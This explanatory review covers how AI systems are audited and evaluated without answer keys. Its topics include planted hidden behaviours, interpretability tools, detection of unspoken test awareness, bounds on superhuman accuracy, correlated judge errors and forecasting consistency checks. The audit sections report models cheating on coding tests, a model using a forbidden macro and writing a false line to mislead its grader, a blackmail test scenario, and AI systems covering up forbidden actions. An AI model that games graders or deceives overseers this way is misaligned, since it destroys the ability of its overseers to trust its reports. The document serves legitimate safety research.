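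Tools that read or change activations did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best of these tools. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

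SAEs did help in individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance gave it a topic to ask about. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting methods. On the models that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general coding questions and never considered that the models might be cheating. As with the chocolate feature in the Haiku game, the SAE's features pointed to the subject of the fault, but the auditor still had to work out the fault itself.

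Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can find good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sometimes the agent barely uses the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. A noisy tool can also mislead the agent. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. A more capable agent might handle both problems better, so some of these results could reflect the limits of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, more than those of the tools.

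How the models learned their faults also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from chats and received the stricter training. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A study that used only the easiest type would have made most of the tools look useful.

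The benchmark's scoring is generous because an auditor can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. Both limitations would matter in a real audit, which has no answer key to identify the correct guess.

Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures tools in a similar way and also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. *AuditBench* also came out before NLAs, so it does not compare them with the best prompting methods. In November 2026, Shone and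 Dunlap reported that individual neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but those behaviours were also planted.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Researchers cannot make an answer key for some faults. One of Anthropic's safety tests puts Claude in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will use the affair to blackmail him. If Claude refuses because it suspects a test, the refusal is weak evidence about what it would do in a real company.

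Claude sometimes mentions such suspicions in its written reasoning, but it may still have them when it doesn't mention them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it handles) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. Even then, the rate of type hints was 7 percentage points higher in test-like tasks than in ordinary ones for one model, and 65 points higher for another.

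Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A transcript counted as aware if a grader model found awareness of being tested in at least one of the 50 explanations. In one blackmail transcript where Claude wrote nothing about a test, an explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

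Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. That agreement alone does not make the method reliable. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of explanations, 39% of transcripts with 50 explanations each would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). It is therefore essential to compare the results with those from ordinary use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from its chat service. Both flagged coding transcripts were about designing evaluations.

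Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the 4% from Claude Code as a rough noise level and looked for tests with a rate above 5%. They found 10 out of 16, and in 7 of those Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The 4% noise level is based on only two cases in 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, though the much lower rate on ordinary chat makes a high noise level less likely.

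### Three substitutes for an answer key

No one can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether their measure moved in the same direction.

The comparison between tests and ordinary use was one such check. For the second, which used steering, the researchers took the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matching prompt that did not, then added or subtracted this difference while Claude worked. On all six tests they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it. The third check used more realistic prompts. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Across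 11 tests, measured awareness on the rewritten prompts was equal to or lower than on the originals, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The results of each check have another possible explanation. The steering experiment adds the idea of a test directly to the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have detected the addition whether or not Claude came to believe it was being tested. The other two checks changed the text, and an NLA that only recognised the style of an exam question would have given the same results. The grader was supposed to exclude explanations that merely describe a task's format, but it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. A person could recognise the style of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without believing they were being tested.

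The checks are stronger together. The model recognising the format cannot easily explain the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same, and the effect of realistic prompts cannot be explained by the model detecting an added vector. The measure probably responds to something like suspicion, but familiarity with the questions could still account for some of the rate on tests such as SWE-bench.

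Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, such as whether one version of a test arouses more suspicion than another. A rate of 20% does not show how strongly Claude suspects a test, or mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If mentions of testing occur independently, a test that scores 16% with 50 tokens would score about 8% with 25 and 29% with 100.

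The NLA can also miss awareness that Claude states openly, and on the blackmail test Claude mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens from a reply of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. But even the explanations for tokens right next to such remarks did not mention awareness, so sampling is not the only cause. A low score is therefore poor evidence that Claude suspects nothing.

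A simpler approach would be to ask Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a follow-up question gives Claude the chance to notice clues it had overlooked, and because a deceptive model might lie. They accept that simple classifiers trained on activations might also work. They did not compare the NLA with either alternative, so it is unclear whether such a resource-intensive method is necessary.

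### Audits before release and monitoring in use

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The two Opus cases described earlier, the unexpected Russian replies and the rigged calculator, began with something odd in a transcript, which the NLA then helped to explain. In another case, Claude kept giving wrong answers to maths problems, such as 48 when its own working repeatedly came to 24. The researchers suspected it had memorised wrong answers from its training data and used the NLA to investigate.

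In the Mythos case, the instructions for a training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about how a grader would see its work and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of this appeared in what the model wrote. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the NLA added only a possible motive, which is the hardest part to confirm.

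In all these cases, the researchers already had a suspicious transcript. Using an NLA to watch for unknown problems across all of a model's work is much harder, because reading 50 activations takes about 25,000 tokens per transcript. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. SAEs and simple classifiers need far less computing power, so a developer could run these tools on every transcript and use the NLA only on those the tools flag.

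Anthropic nevertheless runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this but cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The test results are consistent with that caution. An NLA that finds a planted motive in about one run in seven can add to other safeguards, but developers who relied on it alone would miss most of what they were looking for.

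### What the research should aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep improving such tools or to work towards a full account of how models compute their answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Nanda, Smith and colleagues want to choose problems where interpretability has an advantage over other methods, and to measure progress by experiments on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. They still see a place for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that it produced something useful.

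The DeepMind team had already reported negative results for SAEs in practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field. In the auditing games, SAEs also did not help reliably, either in the Haiku game or overall in *AuditBench*, where well-organised prompting beat every tool that used the model's internals. Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, with a more successful example, Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

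Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and translating activations into text has been easier. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

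The team also had more immediate work after Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, because investigators wanted to know what the models had been thinking. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could become less effective as the technology develops.

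This is a good reason to want tools that read activations, but it does not show that current ones can replace written reasoning when it stops being informative. The closest test so far is the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which revealed little in conversation. On these models, the tools that read or change activations made the auditor slightly worse. NLAs, which *AuditBench* did not include, might have done better, and the best evidence for this is their results in the Haiku game.

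Many researchers still aim to explain models' mechanisms in full. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of that approach, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, and lists Lee Sharkey, Chris Olah and Lucius Bushnaq among them. It describes the approach as aimed at the worst case. One such case would be a model that deliberately hides a dangerous goal. If an auditor using today's tools finds nothing wrong with such a model, the auditor has learned very little.

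Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden motive, and an audit finds such motives 15% of the time with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive falls only to 46%. Ten independent audits that found nothing would lower it to about 16%, but real audits are unlikely to be independent. If a tool cannot detect a particular fault, repeating the audit will not help. Detection can also vary widely between faults. In *AuditBench*, the auditor that could only chat with the model identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17.

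Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants deeper understanding for a related reason. It could put limits on the errors a model might make. Without such limits, some businesses will not use AI where a few mistakes could do great harm. The law also sometimes requires an explanation, as with mortgage decisions. An audit that looks for particular faults cannot provide such limits, however many faults it finds.

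Studying a model's mechanisms may also reveal faults that the model cannot describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when a method that examines its mechanisms can detect it, and an NLA might then miss it too. Detecting a trigger does not require a full account of the model, though, and a method that did it reliably would also meet DeepMind's standard of solving a practical problem. The two approaches may therefore overlap more than their stated goals suggest.

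## Estimating superhuman accuracy without an answer key

Auditing games have an answer key because researchers planted the faults. For most tests of ability, people wrote the answer key, so a model's score cannot show that it has become more accurate than those people. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, looked for superhuman performance in models that learn by imitation and found little clear evidence, partly because many benchmarks treat human labels as correct. But if several people answer the same questions, their agreement with each other and with the model can reveal more about the model's accuracy than a score does.

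### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose two people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

The calculation also works backwards. A researcher who sees 82% agreement, and assumes that the two people are equally accurate, can work out that each is right 90% of the time. Now suppose a model agrees with each of them 87.6% of the time. If m is the model's accuracy, then

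0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.876

m = (0.876 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.97

The researcher has shown that the model is better than its graders without knowing the right answer to a single question.

The people don't have to be equally accurate. If judges i and j make independent errors and agree on a share c of the questions, their accuracies satisfy

2c − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three judges give three of these equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies, provided that none of them is at chance.

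However, the equations have a second solution. If both people were right only 10% of the time, they would still agree 82% of the time, and the model would be right 3% of the time. Swapping every right answer for the wrong one leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so no amount of agreement data can rule out the second solution. Ten questions with known answers would normally be enough to tell 90% from 10%. Without such questions, the researcher has to assume that people are mostly right.

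### Bounds on the people and the model

People's errors are rarely independent, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) replace the exact calculation with two bounds that allow for some overlap in errors. They assume each question has one true label, which nobody observes.

The bound on people starts from the fact that two people agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person being right never makes another less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

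average human accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement)

The proven version also compares each person with themselves, which counts as 100% agreement and makes U too high for small panels. Xu and colleagues mostly use an approximation that leaves out these comparisons, though it can be slightly too low if some people are more accurate than others. In the example above, the approximation gives √0.82 = 90.6%, just over the true 90%.

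The lower bound on the model's accuracy is L, the rate at which it agrees with the people's majority vote. When the vote is right, a model that agrees with it is also right, so agreement can overstate accuracy only when the vote is wrong. If the model is at least as likely to give the right answer in those cases as any particular wrong one, its accuracy is at least L. An ordinary benchmark score against majority labels is a lower bound of this kind.

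The rule is to certify the model as better than the average person if L is greater than U. With three people who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the model, which is right 97% of the time, agrees with it 94.4% of the time. That exceeds both U (90.6%) and the stricter version of U (93.8%), so the model passes. But the majority vote is slightly more accurate than the model, so the certificate is much weaker than the strict definition of superhuman performance, which requires beating the best available people.

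Agreement rates measured on N questions contain sampling error, so the method splits the gap between L and U into two safety margins, t for the model and s for the people:

L − t = √(U² + s)

confidence ≥ 1 − exp(−2Nt²) − exp(−2Ns²)

A search finds the split that gives the highest confidence. This confidence accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

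The theory also shows that a model can be right more often than people agree with each other, contrary to a common belief. In the example, people agree only 82% of the time, while the model is right 97% of the time.

### Tests on coloured shapes and language tasks

To check the method against known answers, Xu and colleagues generated images containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes. In one task, ten crowdworkers picked the most common of three colours in each of 100 images. In the other, they picked the most common of five shapes. They were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes.

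Both assumptions held. A worker's accuracy rose to 85.0% on colours and 58.6% on shapes when another worker was right. When the reference answer was wrong, the weaker of two models got the shape right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. The stronger model passed the test on colours with more than four workers and on shapes with more than six. The weaker model was only slightly better than people on colours, and the bounds were too close together to show the difference clearly.

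These conditions were favourable because the models learned from other generated images and not from the workers' answers, so they were unlikely to share the workers' mistakes.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results on two older language benchmarks. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to classify how positive or negative a sentence is, using either two or five categories. In SNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

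| | SST, five categories | SST, two categories | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 2,210 | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| People per question | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Upper bound on people, proven | 79.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Upper bound on people, approximate | 66.0% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Lower bound on best model | 59.1% | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| Confidence that the model is better | – | 62% | 99.99% |

The SNLI result is strong if the assumptions hold. The gap on two-category SST is almost as large, but SST has fewer than a fifth as many questions, so the confidence is only 62%. The five-category result is inconclusive because the lower bound on the model's accuracy is 59% and the upper bound on people's is 66%, so the model could still be more accurate.

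These tasks have no true labels, so the assumptions are untested on them. The assumptions are also less likely to hold here than for the coloured shapes, because language models usually train on answers collected the same way as the test answers and can learn the same mistakes.

### How a model can beat the people it imitates

A model trained only on human answers could be more accurate than the people who gave them. The simplest explanation is that the model averages out their mistakes. Suppose 60% of people get each question right and the rest make scattered errors. A model trained on all their answers learns to give the right answer a probability of about 60%. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it will be right about 60% of the time, like a typical person, but if it always gives the most probable answer, it will be right every time.

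A setting called the sampling temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1 the model follows the learned probabilities, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model that perfectly imitates a group of equally represented experts cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, but can at a low enough temperature if the experts' most common answers are better than the best expert's.

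They tested this on chess by training small models on moves from online games by players rated below a set limit. At a temperature near 0, models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the model with the 1,000 limit by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. One would expect this pattern if lower temperature helped mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

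A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied, which may have left fewer individual errors to cancel out. They caution that averaging out errors does not show that a model can find solutions no expert could.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 people who each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on what these people wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also considered two other ways a model could outperform the people it learns from. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn about water from hydrologists and about insects from entomologists. It can also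 combine facts that no single person knew together, for example by learning which town someone was born in from one writer and which country that town is in from another.

Cunningham adds that people can often recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, so a model that has learned their judgments could search for a text they would rate highly. He also says that averaging and specialisation can easily beat the best person overall, but that beating whoever is best on each question requires something more, such as combining knowledge or noticing patterns that people missed.

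### Mistakes that people and models share

Averaging removes mistakes that vary from person to person but keeps the ones most people make. Methods based on agreement can therefore rank a model above people even when the model is worse.

Suppose 30% of the questions on a yes-or-no test concern popular myths, each of which 80% of people believe. On the other questions, each person is right 95% of the time. A model trained on many people's answers always gives the majority's answer, so it gets every question about a myth wrong and all the others right.

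| | True accuracy | Estimate assuming independent errors | Bound, with a large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 72.5% | 91% | At most 92% |
| Model | 70% | 99% | At least 100% |

The bound on people is true but loose, because shared mistakes raise their agreement. The bound on the model is false, because it depends on the model being right at least as often as it repeats the mistake when the majority is wrong, and this model repeats the mistake every time. The ranking would be correct if myths made up less than 20% of the test, but both estimates would still be too high. The votes would show that people disagree more on some questions, but not that the majority is wrong on those questions.

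Xu and colleagues therefore recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions. For images, Cunningham suggests photographing real dogs and then blurring the pictures, so that the photographer knows what is in each picture even if nobody else can tell. It is harder to think of an equivalent for, say, an untested scientific hypothesis.

The estimate of m also becomes unreliable when people do little better than guess, because its divisor is 2a − 1, where a is the people's accuracy, and this approaches zero as a approaches 50%. With a grader who is right 90% of the time, about 260 questions are enough to estimate the 97% model's accuracy to within five percentage points. With a grader who is right 55% of the time, it takes about 38,000, even if the grader's accuracy is known exactly. A grader who is right 50% of the time agrees with every model half the time, however accurate the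 model is. The bounds fail more safely here. A perfect model would get a lower bound of 50%, below the people's upper bound of 71%, so it would not pass.

High average accuracy can hide this problem. If people do well on most of a test but guess on the hardest tenth, their agreement with the model contains almost no information about that tenth, where the model's advantage may be largest.

Open-ended answers do not fit the theory, because it requires one correct label per question. Two good summaries of an article may have hardly a sentence in common. Researchers can ask people to rate the summaries instead, but consistent ratings may not measure what the researchers want. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. On average, the model's ratings correlated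 at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article was summarised and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did. The experts had also seen each other's scores before a second round of rating, so the panels differed in method as well as expertise. Either panel would look reliable because its members agreed with each other, and a researcher who had only one panel would not know that the other disagreed.

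### Using other models as judges

If people are not accurate enough, a researcher could try other models as judges, provided that their errors are independent. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) shows that three such judges are enough to estimate their accuracy on questions with two possible labels, even if a judge is more accurate on one label than on the other. The three can answer a question in eight patterns, such as yes, yes, no. The frequencies of these patterns fit only two solutions for each judge's accuracy on each label, the correct one and the mirror solution. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the one with the higher total accuracy.

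In one test, three small neural networks classified 20,000 US census records by employment status. Each was trained on different records and different facts about each person, to keep their errors nearly independent. The rarer label was correct for 2,000 records. The algebra estimated 1,776, while a majority vote gave 3,583. The algebra also indicated that the outvoted network was usually right in three of the voting patterns. Using that network's label in those cases would have reduced the number of wrong labels from 3,003 to 1,720, although always choosing the more common label would have produced only 2,000 errors.

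The method includes a partial check on its main assumption, that errors are independent. Its solution contains a square root, which must come out as an exact fraction if the errors in the sample are perfectly independent, so an irrational result proves that they are not. But a few coincidences could also make the result irrational, so the check cannot distinguish harmless overlap from a serious shared mistake.

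Similar methods existed before language models. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates accuracies from how classifiers' predictions vary together. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses logical constraints between categories, and its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets.

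Language models are poor candidates for independent judges because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

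A model used as an answer key has the same defect as a key written by people. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger ones, because they could not credit right answers they had missed.

Adding more judges may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on its benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which one.

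Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the part of this problem that comes from inaccuracy from the part that comes from correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are uncorrelated, they both accept 1% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.25, about the average for the text outputs in the study, they both accept 3.25%. Among the 15 open models tested, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

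Choosing models from different families, a common precaution, did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues judged the claims with simple classifiers trained on the models' activations, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

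Disagreement can sometimes prove that a judge is unreliable without assuming the judges are independent. Suppose two judges compare 25 pairs of answers, and judge A prefers the first answer 20 times while judge B prefers it twice. If the first answer is better in five or more pairs, judge B recognises at most two of them, or 40%. If it is better in four or fewer, the second answer is better in at least 21, and judge A chose the second answer only five times. One of the judges must therefore be under 50% accurate on one kind of pair. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to 25 comparisons from a chatbot benchmark. The method can expose a very bad judge, but it cannot detect a problem when both judges make the same mistakes.

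## Partial checks on answers nobody can grade

Agreement between judges reveals little about answers to the questions people find hardest, but graders can check some of those answers in other ways. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof, even if no person could have written it. Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, and the rules of a game determine who won. Other tasks, such as setting a country's long-term strategy, have no such test. For those, a grader can look for contradictions in the model's answers or get help in judging them.

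### Catching a model in a contradiction

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not happening. The true probabilities add up to 100%, but the model's add up to 120%, so at least one of its forecasts is off by 10 points or more. We can tell this without knowing the right probability or waiting for the outcome.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester needs a rule of the form

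P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here P is a relation between questions, such as one being the negation of the other, that a person can verify. Q is the relation that the correct answers must then have, such as adding up to 1. If the model's answers break Q, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which.

The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a complicated position nobody knows the correct rating, but it should stay the same if the two players swap colours. It should also barely change after Leela plays the move it considers best, because the rating already assumes good play.

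| Change to the position | Positions | Rating moves by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected (no pawns) | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's own best move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A shift of 0.5 is the difference between an even position and one where Leela's expected score is 75%. Leela's evaluation shifted by at least that much after its recommended move in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but gave Black no chance of winning after that move was played.

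Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures with a program that gradually altered positions to make Leela contradict itself as with random sampling.

Failing a consistency check shows only that some of Leela's ratings are wrong. It is not evidence against superhuman performance, because Leela still beats every human player.

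Fluri and colleagues found many more contradictions in forecasts by language models. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of pairs, and its answers to reworded versions of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, and seriously violated it in 58.8% of cases. Asking GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut the negation failures to 2.9% but did not help with the other two checks.

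To test legal judgments, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

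### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass these checks and still be badly wrong. If it rains on 70% of days and a model always gives a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain, its two forecasts add up to 100%, but each is off by 40 points.

If forecasts are treated as betting prices, inconsistent ones allow a guaranteed profit. Given 60% forecasts for two opposite outcomes, a bettor can sell a ticket on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever outcome occurs. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts rules out such a profit if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this and similar theorems to test AI systems without labelled answers, but stresses that the distribution that fits could be a terrible one.

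Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where prices move with each trade. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, the profit is

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both pairs miss 100% by 10 points. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a few points can be the difference between unlikely and nearly impossible. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded 0.01 on more than half of the negation pairs. (That threshold is lower than the one for GPT-4 above, so the two failure rates are not comparable.)

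Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25. On two sets of questions, violations of one rule for conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that broke the rule more were, if anything, more accurate.

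Some of this relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Even errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. They note that always answering 50% would pass several of the checks.

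More recent forecasters still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and had it answer clusters of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. A smaller model then read all the forecasts in a cluster and their reasoning, and revised the forecasts together. This reduced consistency violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The smaller model's training also rewarded accuracy on past questions, so greater consistency may not explain all of the improvement in the Brier score.

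Two other methods in the comparison removed every measured consistency violation, so a consistency check would have rated both sets of forecasts as perfect. One method moved the forecasts to a consistent set of numbers and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The other asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts without any special training, and made the score 4.0% worse.

The result can also depend on how researchers get a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation violation of 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B when the model wrote out its probabilities, and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first-token probabilities.

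### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. But a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast, because an event with a 30% chance often happens. A high score may also only mean that the questions were easy, like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other on the same questions.

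Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but this does not show that the teams are equally good. A lead of 0.26 with that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could really be six points better. Showing that a one-point lead was more than luck would take roughly 40 times as many questions.

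On this evidence, the bots are not yet superhuman by the strict definition, because four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Bots have done better in other contests. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July its organisers announced that the two groups were probably level (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

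Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters, though the superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. If both people and models do about as well as the price, a tie between them may mostly show that both know when not to depart from it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly complains that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells its superforecasters' predictions, but Dominus's figures support its concern.

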